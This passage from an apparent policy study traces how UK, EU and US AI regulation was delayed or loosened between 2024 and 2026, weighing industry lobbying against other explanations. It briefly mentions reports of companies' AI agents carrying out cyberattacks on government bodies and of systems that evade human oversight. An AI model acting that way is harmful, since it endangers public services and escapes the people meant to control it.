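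Kyle's remark is the closest any minister in this case came to admitting industry influence. It was about planning rules and the Regulatory Innovation Office, which works with regulators on new technologies, rather than the AI bill. Labour had already promised that office in its manifesto, so the investment summit didn't produce it. The remark still shows that Kyle saw meeting industry's requests as a way to win investment.

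In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a growth strategy by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and accepted all 50 of its recommendations in full or in part. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, told peers that nobody could doubt the government's wish to welcome AI companies, but that the benefits for citizens were less clear (*42 Lord Clement-Jones debates*, Parallel Parliament, which republishes the official record). Kyle had told MPs in December that work on the plan had been under way since the beginning. The government therefore started the growth plan and the safety bill together but published only the plan.

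The Paris summit followed in February. On its first day, Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords that the government remained "committed to bringing forward legislation" and was still refining its proposals (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The next day, Vance attacked excessive regulation, and Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. That month it also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

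### One story about Washington

Two weeks after Paris, The Guardian reported that ministers had put the bill back to the summer of 2025 so as to align with the Trump administration. Other publications repeated it:

- Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed repeated delays to fear of a backlash from Washington.
- City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* added that ministers hesitated to discourage AI investment, particularly from American firms.
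- Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI Bill to align with the US* (2025), a law firm's note, linked the delay to the refusal to sign in Paris.

Lewis Silkin, Jackson and Computing's column all cite The Guardian, and City AM refers to the same three unnamed Labour sources, so these reports do not independently confirm one another. One of those sources said the bill was "properly in the background". Sources inside the governing party are well placed to know, but they may prefer to blame an unpopular foreign president for a decision ministers made for their own reasons.

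Lord Holmes, a peer who had introduced his own AI bill, accused the government of "siding instead with the US and Big Tech". Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons technology committee, said her committee had asked Vallance whether the bill's absence was a response to Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of Europe's approach. The technology department replied that it still intended to legislate, in a way that would "incentivise innovation and investment", and that it would consult the public in due course.

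Jackson also cites a Microsoft report which estimated that a five-year delay in adopting AI could cost Britain more than £150 billion. This shows how a large benefit can enter an argument about a small rule. The bill would have required a handful of developers to submit their models for tests, and nobody had proposed a five-year delay for anyone else.

### A bill for systems that don't exist

By April 2025 the planned law covered much less. Vallance told MPs that it would deal with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) and superintelligence (AI that surpasses them). Hersey (2025) reported in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist* that it would leave out anything existing regulators already covered. The manifesto had aimed at companies already building the most powerful models, but under Vallance's description, no model then on sale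 would clearly have fallen within the law.

In June the government changed course again. Kyle dropped the short bill in favour of a "comprehensive" one that would also include new copyright rules, according to Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*. It would come in the next parliamentary session, probably after May 2026. Artists had been protesting against the government's copyright plans. The change tied a fairly simple measure on testing to one of the most contentious arguments in British technology policy, so neither could proceed until both were ready.

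Kyle left the post in September 2025, and his successor, Liz Kendall, took over the bill. According to press reports in March 2026, it had been delayed again, to 2027.

The session that ministers had been waiting for opened on 13 May 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a law firm's monthly review, found 37 bills in the King's Speech but no plan for further AI regulation. The closest measure was the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could test new products, including AI.

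Lack of parliamentary time is therefore a poor explanation. Ministers found room for 37 bills, and two weeks earlier they had finished passing a Crime and Policing Act with several AI provisions. It made it an offence to make or supply AI tools adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, and created another offence for tools that generate fake intimate images. It also strengthened platforms' duties to stop such images appearing. Labour had acted on the second half of its manifesto sentence but not the first. The deepfake offences fall mostly on people and firms that ministers do not want to attract, while compulsory testing would fall on the companies they were asking to invest.

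### The position in autumn 2026

By July 2026, Andy Burnham, also of Labour, had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and disbanded the technology department. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that peers pressed the new government on what this meant for AI and science. Disbanding the department also makes research harder, because anyone seeking papers on the bill must now find out which department took them over.

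In September the government began to sound less sure that existing law was enough. A spokesperson said, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). At Labour's conference soon afterwards, Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to develop a global code for AI. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, placed these remarks alongside reports that American companies' AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

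The government then considered a narrower approach. On 12 October, it announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including systems that evade human oversight. Narayan said in the release that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

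Within days, ministers tabled a new clause. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a comment piece opposing the clause, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and punish refusal. The powers would apply to a model's developer if an energy company or data centre relied on the model and the developer counted as a critical supplier. If Smith has described it correctly, the clause would raise Britain's score for legal force from 0 to 2 in those sectors. Smith mainly objects that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament would have about one day to examine it. Companies and campaigners would also have had little time to lobby over the text.

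The clause didn't satisfy MPs. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, mandatory incident reporting, and any power to stop a release. It noted that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee the institute access to a model before release.

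The committee also answered the growth argument in economic terms. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy, then argued that people and businesses won't adopt AI they don't trust, and that recent incidents had damaged trust. On this view, safety rules are part of growth policy. The argument is plausible, but the estimates don't measure how much of AI's benefit would depend on regulation.

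### Losing access to the models

On 1 December Burnham confirmed that a cyberattack, probably using AI tools, had hit the Department for Work and Pensions. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that he set out four principles, including human control and independent verification, but no new law. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, called for testing before release to become the norm.

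Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, then ruled out making it a legal duty. He told the BBC on 6 December that a law might mean Britain "lost access to the frontier models", and that no country could pass one alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

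Reynolds argued that Britain is too dependent on foreign companies to set terms for them. This isn't industry optimism, because he didn't argue that the risks were small or the benefits certain. Some of his argument is plainly true, since firms based in the United States and China build most of the leading models. According to The Guardian, officials also fear that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American tools.

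The size of the danger is less clear. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that developers released 7% of models later in Britain than in the United States, or not at all. The figure for the EU was 11%. Britain had no AI law, so its 7% must have other causes. The EU had a comprehensive AI law and stricter competition rules, yet its figure was only four points higher. If Britain passed a law like the EU's, the extra delays might be modest.

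Those figures cover ordinary releases, not the institute's early access, which companies grant voluntarily and can withdraw. A statutory duty would make that access mandatory, but only for companies that want to sell in Britain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, relies on that point when he says Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in the country. The central disagreement is whether a leading company would give up the British market to avoid a test, and neither man has offered evidence.

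### Kyle's meetings

The official lists of ministers' meetings show that Kyle saw technology companies early and often. The information release by DSIT, the former technology department, gives dates for five meetings in his first ten weeks or so:

| Date in 2024 | Meeting | Papers released |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Amazon | None listed |
| 9 July | Meta (Nick Clegg) | Briefing and readout |
| 16 July | Competition and Markets Authority | Briefing and readout |
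| 14 August | Roundtable with Google, Amazon Web Services, Startup Coalition and others | Briefing only |
| 10 September | Microsoft | Briefing and readout |

The roundtable matters most because its briefing is titled "AI Regulation" and it took place while ministers were planning a bill for the end of the year. The forum was closed, so a readout would be the most useful document missing from the release.

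The five meetings were chosen for a request about the technology industry, so they are not a representative sample of Kyle's diary. One was with a public regulator that has often opposed large technology companies. Computing's column relays a wider account from The Times, which found that Kyle met executives from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in his first three months, and also lists Apple, TikTok, X, Anthropic and Nvidia.

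The column gives no figure for his meetings with charities, unions, academics or artists, so it can't show that companies had more than their share. Meeting technology companies is part of a technology secretary's job. A fair count would sort every outside organisation in the department's published meeting lists by type, for the whole of Kyle's term and his predecessor's, and separate meetings about AI rules from those about data centres or online safety. Even then, a low count for charities might mean that they asked for fewer meetings.

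### Washington or the companies

American pressure and company lobbying are hard to separate because both concerned the same clause, on compulsory testing. That clause would have applied mainly to American companies, so the Trump administration and the companies had similar reasons to dislike it. The order of events helps separate the two influences at some stages.

| Step | Evidence for Washington | Evidence for AI companies | Other explanations |
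|---|---|---|---|
| No bill in the July 2024 programme | None: Biden was president and had joined the Bletchley testing statement | Kyle met Amazon and Meta eight days before | The government was two weeks old |
| End-of-2024 date missed, then put back to summer 2025 | Unnamed Labour sources gave it as the reason | Roundtable on AI regulation in August 2024 | A growth plan and a drive for investment |
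| Short bill replaced, June 2025 | Still a possible motive | No known request for a broader bill | The copyright dispute |
| Legal duty to test rejected, December 2026 | Reynolds cited rivalry between the US and China | Companies control the access he feared losing | Real doubt that one country can act alone |

Other causes better explain the first and third steps. In July 2024 the new government had little choice because it had no draft, and in 2025 a row caused by artists made the bill bigger.

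The delay as a whole is consistent with industry influence, but the stronger evidence points to Washington. The companies had the chance to argue for a delay, and a delay followed, but no evidence from inside government shows what they asked for. The Guardian's sources attributed the delay to the American administration. If a minister confirmed their account on the record, the grade for the 2025 postponement would change to "better explained otherwise". The grade would move toward industry influence if the readout of the August roundtable showed companies asking ministers to wait and officials agreeing.

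The two explanations may also be the same one. By March 2025 a senior Meta executive had said that the company would take its concerns about EU regulation directly to Trump, and a company could have done the same with concerns about British regulation.

The Paris speeches can have played only a small part in the bill's delay. Ministers had already missed their end-of-2024 target when Vance spoke, and Vallance was still promising a law the day before. The speeches may have made it easier for ministers to miss the summer date too.

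Carpenter and Moss treat deregulation that voters have approved as less likely to be regulatory capture. British voters had elected a party that promised a stricter rule, so the delay is more suspicious than a similar change in the United States, where Trump had campaigned for lighter rules. But this doesn't show that companies intended or caused the delay.

### Copyright: a dispute the AI companies lost

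AI developers train their models on large numbers of books, songs, pictures and articles. In Britain they generally need a licence to copy protected works for this purpose. In December 2024 the government consulted on changing the law. Under its preferred option, companies could train on any work they had lawful access to unless its owner had opted out.

That would have moved the law towards what technology companies wanted, though not all the way. OpenAI criticised the option in its March 2025 letter to the White House because the company wanted broad freedom to train without opt-outs. The idea need not have come from lobbying, since the EU already had an opt-out rule and a government worried about losing developers to its neighbours could have copied it.

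Writers, musicians and publishers objected that the plan reversed the usual burden, because a copyright owner would have to find out which companies were copying a work and refuse each of them, often without any way of knowing. More than a thousand musicians released a nearly silent album in protest. In the Lords, Kidron led amendments to a data bill that would have made AI companies disclose which works they had used. The government defeated the amendments in the Commons but had to promise a report on the economic effects of its plans. Only about 3% of those who answered the online survey in its consultation supported its preferred option. Campaigners had encouraged people to respond, so the figure reflects who had organised and isn't an estimate of public opinion.

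The government backed down in March 2026. In its later response to a Lords committee, which Osborne Clarke quotes, it said that it "no longer has a preferred option". It also said that it recognised "the strength of feeling on this issue" and would not change copyright law until it was confident that reform would serve the economy and citizens.

By the grades used for the other cases, the copyright outcome is better explained by something other than AI companies' influence, because the law did not change. The creative industries' influence on the reversal narrowly qualifies as documented. Their objections reached ministers before the change, ministers dropped the option they opposed, and the government acknowledged the strength of their feeling when it explained its decision. The lack of convincing economic evidence probably helped as well. Music companies and publishers also had money at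 stake, so the AI companies' defeat was partly a success for another industry lobby.

The creative industries' victory was limited. They kept the existing law but didn't get the disclosure duty, and the law has little effect on training abroad. According to Breese, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its training claim against the developer Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

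The disputes over testing and copyright both ended with no new law. This suited the AI companies on testing, where they only needed ministers to keep waiting. But they needed Parliament to act on copyright, and the creative industries only had to stop it. Access to ministers may explain less than it seems to, since the side that wanted the law left alone won both times.

The copyright result then became an argument against the testing bill. In autumn 2026 Narayan claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading language model in Britain, and that the country had in effect banned superintelligence without a new statute. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said this was an overstatement. A developer who trains on unlicensed works in Britain risks a civil claim from their owners, which is a business cost rather than a ban. Copyright law also does not give the AI Security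 Institute the right to test a model trained in California and sold in London, as the bill was meant to do.

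## The European Union: loosening a law already passed

The European Union delayed duties in a law it had already passed, whereas Britain delayed a bill that the public never saw. A leaked draft, a published proposal and an official explanation of each change make it easier in the EU's case to check whether a forum came before or after the decision that critics blame on it.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were set to start in stages. A few bans applied from February 2025, along with a duty on companies to make sure their staff understood the AI they used. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, followed in August 2025. The largest group, due on 2 August 2026, would require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applications or assess loans, to document the systems,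 control the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. High-risk AI inside products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, had until August 2027.

### Paris and the first requests for a pause

More than 60 companies launched a coalition called the EU AI Champions Initiative at the Paris summit in February 2025, and its investors earmarked €150 billion for AI in Europe over five years. On 11 February, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion.

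The Commission published its general plan for lighter regulation on the same day. Officials must have written it before the summit, so the speeches there can't have produced it. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) links the plan to von der Leyen's political guidelines for her second term and to a 2024 report on competitiveness that the Commission had requested from Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Companies and governments later quoted the report back to the Commission, so shared phrases about competitiveness are poor evidence of who persuaded whom.

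The idea of delaying the AI Act surfaced in the spring. On 26 May, *EU Commission eyes pausing AI Act's entry into application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was considering a delay because of a dispute over a code of practice for AI models, growing resistance from industry, and late technical standards. On 6 June Poland, which then chaired meetings of EU ministers, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, left the option open if standards were not ready. Three days later, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025) reported that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was "very open" to longer deadlines.

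The best-known company letter came later, in early July, when the coalition launched in Paris asked for a two-year "clock-stop" before key duties took effect. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the letter as welcoming "recent discussions" about postponement, so its signatories knew they were joining a debate that officials had already begun. They included Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August.

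The letter therefore can't be the origin of the delay, but industry may still have started the discussion. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) says the trade association had led industry's calls for simplification since early 2025 and published detailed recommendations that June. The association may be overstating its role, but Bertuzzi's report in May, a month before the letter, already listed industry resistance among the Commission's reasons.

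### Copenhagen: a conditional pledge

On 1 October 2025, 28 chief executives met EU leaders at the Copenhagen Competitiveness Summit. The Confederation of Danish Industry hosted it, so it wasn't strictly a government forum, but it took place alongside an official meeting of EU heads of government. *Business leaders call for stronger European competitiveness* (2025), published by the Norwegian defence company Kongsberg, describes an "official handover" of the executives' declaration to leaders including von der Leyen, the French president and the prime ministers of Denmark and Poland.

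Ritzau's *EU's largest companies demand fewer regulations at Copenhagen summit* (2025) reports that the companies offered to raise their investment in Europe by 50% by 2030, but only if the EU delivered reforms, including fewer and simpler rules. Unlike most investment announcements, this one stated what the companies expected in return. But the signatories included the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the shipping company Mærsk and the energy company Ørsted, for which the AI Act was probably a minor concern.

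In her reply, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Copenhagen Competitiveness Summit*, von der Leyen told the executives that "we need deregulation" and described AI as a huge untapped potential, but she did not mention the AI Act. She openly credited companies for spending plans, describing a proposed €400 billion competitiveness fund as "also at your request" and a doubled research budget as one of the executives' "asks". If they had asked for changes to the AI Act that day, she might have acknowledged that too.

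By then the Commission was already collecting evidence on its package of digital amendments, in a consultation that opened on 16 September. ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in standard-setting, devoted its reply to the possible postponement of the AI Act.

Denmark's government is a more plausible link between Copenhagen and the delay. It held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, where national ministers vote on laws. On 14 October it proposed a one-year pause for the high-risk duties, according to MLex's *Danish proposals to simplify EU digital rules include AI law requirements delay* (2025). The two-week gap between Copenhagen and the proposal suggests a connection, but Poland had already promoted a pause in June, and the Czech Republic had wanted one of at least two years.

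### The delay enters the draft

The decisive change can be dated to a few days in November 2025. On 10 November, the law firm CMS summarised a leaked draft of the amendments in *LEAKED* (2025), which lists extra time for watermarking AI-generated content but no delay to the high-risk duties. Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) also reported that day that the draft contained no such delay. By 18 November, a draft that postponed those duties to December 2027 was in circulation. The Commission published the proposal, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November.

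Germany hosted its Summit on European Digital Sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November, the day before publication. Armangau and Genovese (2025) report in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* that the French AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, backed the delay because Europe "simply cannot afford to hinder our companies' ability to innovate". Wildberger called for learning by mistakes, with companies building products first. Both ministers repeated industry's arguments, but the delay was already in the draft they were discussing. Wildberger had also supported longer deadlines in June, so the Berlin summit didn't change his mind.

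The difference between the leaked draft and the later one is still unexplained. The leak may have been several weeks old, or officials may have left out the delay until commissioners had settled it. Governments or companies may also have persuaded the Commission to add the delay in those last days. Requests under the EU's access-to-documents law for the early November drafts and for records of Virkkunen's meetings that month would help distinguish between these explanations.

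### What the amendment changed

The Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk AI start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for systems such as recruitment tools or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the Council rejected the link to the Commission's confirmation and fixed the start dates at the two deadlines, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Companies had asked for a 24-month delay and got the longest the Commission had proposed, which was 16 months for recruitment tools and 12 for products.

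Lawmakers had to finish by the old deadline of 2 August 2026, or the high-risk duties would take effect without the standards meant to explain them. Anyone who disliked the rest of the package had to weigh that risk. DIGITALEUROPE also complained about the time pressure, though for the opposite reason, since it wanted a quick pause followed by a fuller rewrite of the Act. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 27 July as the date it took effect, six days before the deadline.

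The table sorts the main changes by the six components of strictness.

| Component | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | The Commission can no longer give codes of practice general validity across the EU | No change |
| Coverage | Machinery leaves the Act's direct control, and fewer parts count as "safety components" | New bans cover makers and users of "nudification" systems |
| Duties before release | Shorter registration forms and simpler paperwork for more firms | Image generators need reasonable safeguards against sexual deepfakes |
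| Deadlines | High-risk duties start 12 or 16 months later | The new bans apply from 2 December 2026 |
| Penalties | Mid-sized firms can get leniency once kept for small ones | The Act's highest fines apply to the new bans |
| Enforcement body | No change | The Commission's AI Office gains powers over more systems |

On the numerical scale, the rules for recruitment tools and similar systems score 10 out of 12 both before and after the law was loosened. The 16 months without the duties should be recorded beside the score.

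The delay also means the rules will cover fewer systems. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarifies that selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same model. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged after December without meeting the new requirements.

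Some concessions shrank before the final law passed. The leaked draft would have delayed fines for missing watermarks until August 2027. The published proposal gave providers of existing systems until February 2027 to comply, and the final law gave them until 2 December 2026. The Commission also wanted to end companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, but lawmakers kept a weaker duty to support staff in learning about it. The Commission had also proposed deleting a registration requirement for systems that are used in a sensitive area but that their providers judge not to be high-risk. Lawmakers restored a shortened version. Commission staff had estimated that deleting the requirement would save about €148,500 a year across the EU, or €100 for each of roughly 1,500 companies.

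The nudification ban was not in the Commission's proposal. It covers systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The law attributes the ban to the spread of these tools, so new evidence of harm explains it better than anything said at a forum about competitiveness.

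The clearest concession to a single industry went to machinery makers, who will follow the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes the change to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. A wiki is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible given the size of Germany's machine-building industry, and letters from the chancellor's office could confirm it.

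### Late standards and small firms

The official reason for the delay is that European standards bodies were still writing the technical standards that companies can follow to show they meet the high-risk requirements. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it warned that the lack of these standards could jeopardise the start of the requirements. Countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would supervise companies. Without a delay, a firm could have faced fines before the standards were finished and before its country had an authority to answer its questions.

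People outside industry accepted much of this argument. *Digital Omnibus*, by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), recommended tying the deadlines to the standards. The EESC is an EU advisory body that includes employers, trade unions and other civil society groups.

Late standards explain why some delay was reasonable but not why it had to last 16 months. The European Commission carried out no impact assessment for the proposal, arguing that the changes were technical and left no policy options to compare meaningfully. Yet Denmark had proposed a one-year delay, the companies had asked for two years, and the Commission's own plan differed from the one lawmakers adopted. In its staff paper, the Commission acknowledged that postponement could delay the benefits for fundamental rights and called this proportionate, but it compared the delay only with no delay at all.

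The Commission also caused some of the delay, because it was late with guidance it had to publish on the high-risk rules. Companies help write the technical standards, and Birhane and colleagues cite investigations that found outsized industry influence in that work. Unnamed members of Parliament also told Armangau and Genovese that large technology companies had been stalling on compliance. Neither is evidence that companies delayed the standards. Such evidence might be found in the minutes of the standards committees, if they include the affiliations of the people who asked for more time.

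Small firms' costs are a good reason for simpler forms but a weaker one for the delay, because the delay helps the largest companies just as much. The Commission received 106 replies to a dedicated survey of small and medium-sized firms and 513 to its main call for evidence. Its staff paper reports that stakeholders often wanted clearer explanations of the rules more than changes to them.

### Weighing the explanations

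The pattern of changes points to European industry more than American pressure as the cause of the postponement, although Reuters' headline on the proposal attributed it to "Big Tech pushback" (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025, *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027*). The duties on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers, went ahead on time. The postponed duties also burden European banks, employers and manufacturers, and European firms led the July letter. In September 2025 von der Leyen rejected American demands to weaken other digital laws, and in the same speech welcomed a declaration on AI signed by 39 chief executives, according to Kremer, of the consultancy Publyon.

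A general drive for deregulation is a more likely explanation for the loosening. By October 2025 the Commission had proposed six other simplification packages, which von der Leyen said would cut paperwork costs by €8 billion. Industry may have helped start that drive, but the place to look for its influence would be the preparation of the Draghi report in 2024.

The Commission has acknowledged some influence from companies. In 2024 it set up the AI Pact, through which organisations prepare for the Act and some promise to comply early. The Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* counts more than 3,200 members and over 230 organisations that made pledges, and lists as one result that their feedback "informed" the omnibus proposal. *AI Pact marks one year*, also from the Commission, adds that members had raised the need for timely standards and guidance. Most cases lack such an official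 account of companies being heard. But this account covers the omnibus package as a whole and doesn't mention the delay.

The postponement is consistent with industry influence. Companies asked for it, officials heard them before the delay entered the draft, and the text changed in their favor, but late standards explain the change about as well. A Commission note citing the July letter or the Pact's feedback as the reason for the new dates would raise the grade to documented influence. An early November draft attributing the delay only to the standards timetable would lower it.

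The forums themselves had less influence on the postponement. The idea was already months old before the speeches in Copenhagen and Berlin, and the official record links it to standards. Paris may have contributed by bringing together the coalition that later wrote the letter.

### The code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice sets out how they can do it. Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties, and those that don't have to show this some other way.

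The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting from September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the work. About a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups could comment on three drafts before the final version of July 2025. Model developers also had separate workshops with the lead drafters.

Civil society groups argued that this extra access weakened the code. Birhane and colleagues repeat the charge that it was diluted at each stage, until its protections for human rights became optional. The third draft, in March 2025, did move large-scale discrimination from the risks developers must assess to those they could consider. The final text asks developers to consider fundamental rights when identifying risks, but requires a full assessment of only four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss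 of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The drafters' choice has a legal defence. The Act limits this part of the law to risks specific to the most capable models, and discrimination also arises from simple software, which the high-risk rules cover. That defence weakened when the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission pointed to the independence of the experts and to the more than 1,000 stakeholders who had contributed, but the critics' complaint is about whose comments changed the text.

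The shorter list is consistent with industry influence, since developers had better access than their critics, but independent experts applying the Act's definition could also have shortened it. The claim of industry influence is one of the easier ones to test, because the drafts are public and a researcher can match each change to the comments that came before it. Industry did not get everything it wanted. Meta refused to sign the code, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

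### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of many products built on these models, including those made by the same corporate group as the model.

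The Office may struggle with the workload. Commission staff expected it to supervise at least 230 AI systems and up to 100 more inside large online platforms, and estimated that this would take 50 extra enforcement staff, or about one for every seven systems. The final law requires the Commission to provide enough staff but doesn't set a number.

The European Commission can also change how much the Act demands in practice by issuing guidance. When it proposed the omnibus, it promised to prioritize guidance on the Act's research exemptions. A broad reading of those exemptions would leave more of developers' work outside the Act. Companies can lobby over guidance, which needs no vote in Parliament.

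## The United States: from closed forums to a voluntary accord

Unlike the EU, the United States has never had a general AI law to loosen. The Senate consulted nearly every leading AI company in 2023 and produced a list of suggestions. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In September 2026, President Trump signed a one-page safety accord that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had reportedly drafted. By that month some company leaders were asking for more oversight than the president wanted, the opposite of what critics of industry optimism would predict.

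### The Insight Forums

On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a private meeting with more than 60 senators and about two dozen guests. Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023), a law firm's note, lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the guests. Union and civil-rights leaders also came. The meeting was the first of nine AI Insight Forums, which had heard from 165 guests by December, according to Fortune (2023).

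*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records Schumer's argument that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a technology moving this fast. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he wanted to bypass the usual open committees. Afterwards, in a transcript published by Senate Democrats, he praised his guests for having talked "unvarnished". Closed meetings can help, since an executive may admit to a danger in private that he wouldn't mention on television. But Lazzaro (2023) warned the day before the forum that outsiders wouldn't know exactly what happened inside. Senator Josh Hawley stayed away and called the event a cocktail party for big technology companies. Schumer's office later published many guests' written statements, which show what they wanted to argue but not how senators responded.

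At the first session, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. Fortune (2023) carried a report that the executives had "loosely endorsed" regulation. Agreeing to "a role" committed them to little. According to Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023), opinions diverged on a specific proposal by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal for a new federal agency. The companies also disagreed with one another. Altman had told a Senate hearing in May that the government should license powerful models, while IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed licensing.

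The talk at the forum wasn't uniformly optimistic either. Participants said that Musk and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, spoke of threats to humanity's survival, while Bill Gates talked about feeding the hungry. Musk compared the discussion to the 1960s debate over seatbelts. So the critics' claim, as it stands, doesn't fit this forum. A company can fear AI and favour rules in general, yet still object to every particular rule.

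At the second session, on 24 October, Schumer asked who thought AI innovation needed significant federal funding, and every hand went up again.

The result was a roadmap that Schumer and three other senators published in May 2024. Its most definite proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. On most questions about regulation, the senators only encouraged committees to consider legislation. They were firmer about AI-generated child abuse images and supported work on a law against intimate deepfakes. Congress passed one in 2025, the Take It Down Act, which makes publishing such images a crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them.

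The $32 billion figure came from a 2021 report by a national commission on AI and security, not from the forums, which began two years later. Schmidt had chaired that commission, so someone from industry may well have influenced the number.

The lack of binding duties is consistent with industry influence. In September 2023 Schumer was still aiming for comprehensive legislation, by December he called it "exceedingly ambitious", and in May 2024 he left the work to the committees. Companies had nine sessions to argue for lighter rules. But a divided Senate in an election year could have produced the same roadmap without industry pressure, and nothing from inside the working group shows that a company asked Schumer to give up on a single large bill. Staff notes from the sessions are most likely to settle the question.

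### The Action Plan's launch

The administration launched its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 at an event in Washington called "Winning the AI Race". The All-In podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology investors together with members of Congress, hosted it. Because the president used the event to announce official policy, it counts as a government-industry forum even though private bodies ran it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had signed the plan's introduction, was both a presenter of the podcast and Trump's adviser on AI.

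JD Vance, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Lisa Su of its rival AMD all spoke. Trump signed the plan's three accompanying executive orders on stage. In his speech, he called for one federal standard to override the states' rules and said that nobody could expect AI developers to pay for every article or book their models learned from. That position was friendlier to the companies than the plan, which left copyright out.

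Officials had finished the plan and the orders before the event began, so its effect on them gets the grade "better explained otherwise". Industry could still have shaped them earlier. Sacks was a technology investor himself, so he didn't need a forum to learn what other investors thought. This is close to what Kwak called cultural capture, though nobody can separate the influence of Sacks's background from his other reasons for holding the same views.

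### The fight over state laws

With no federal law, the states wrote their own AI rules, and many companies wanted Washington to stop them. In March 2025 OpenAI and others asked for that in their Action Plan submissions. In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The timing and the House text are consistent with industry influence, but the idea was older than the submissions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had proposed a similar pause in 2024.

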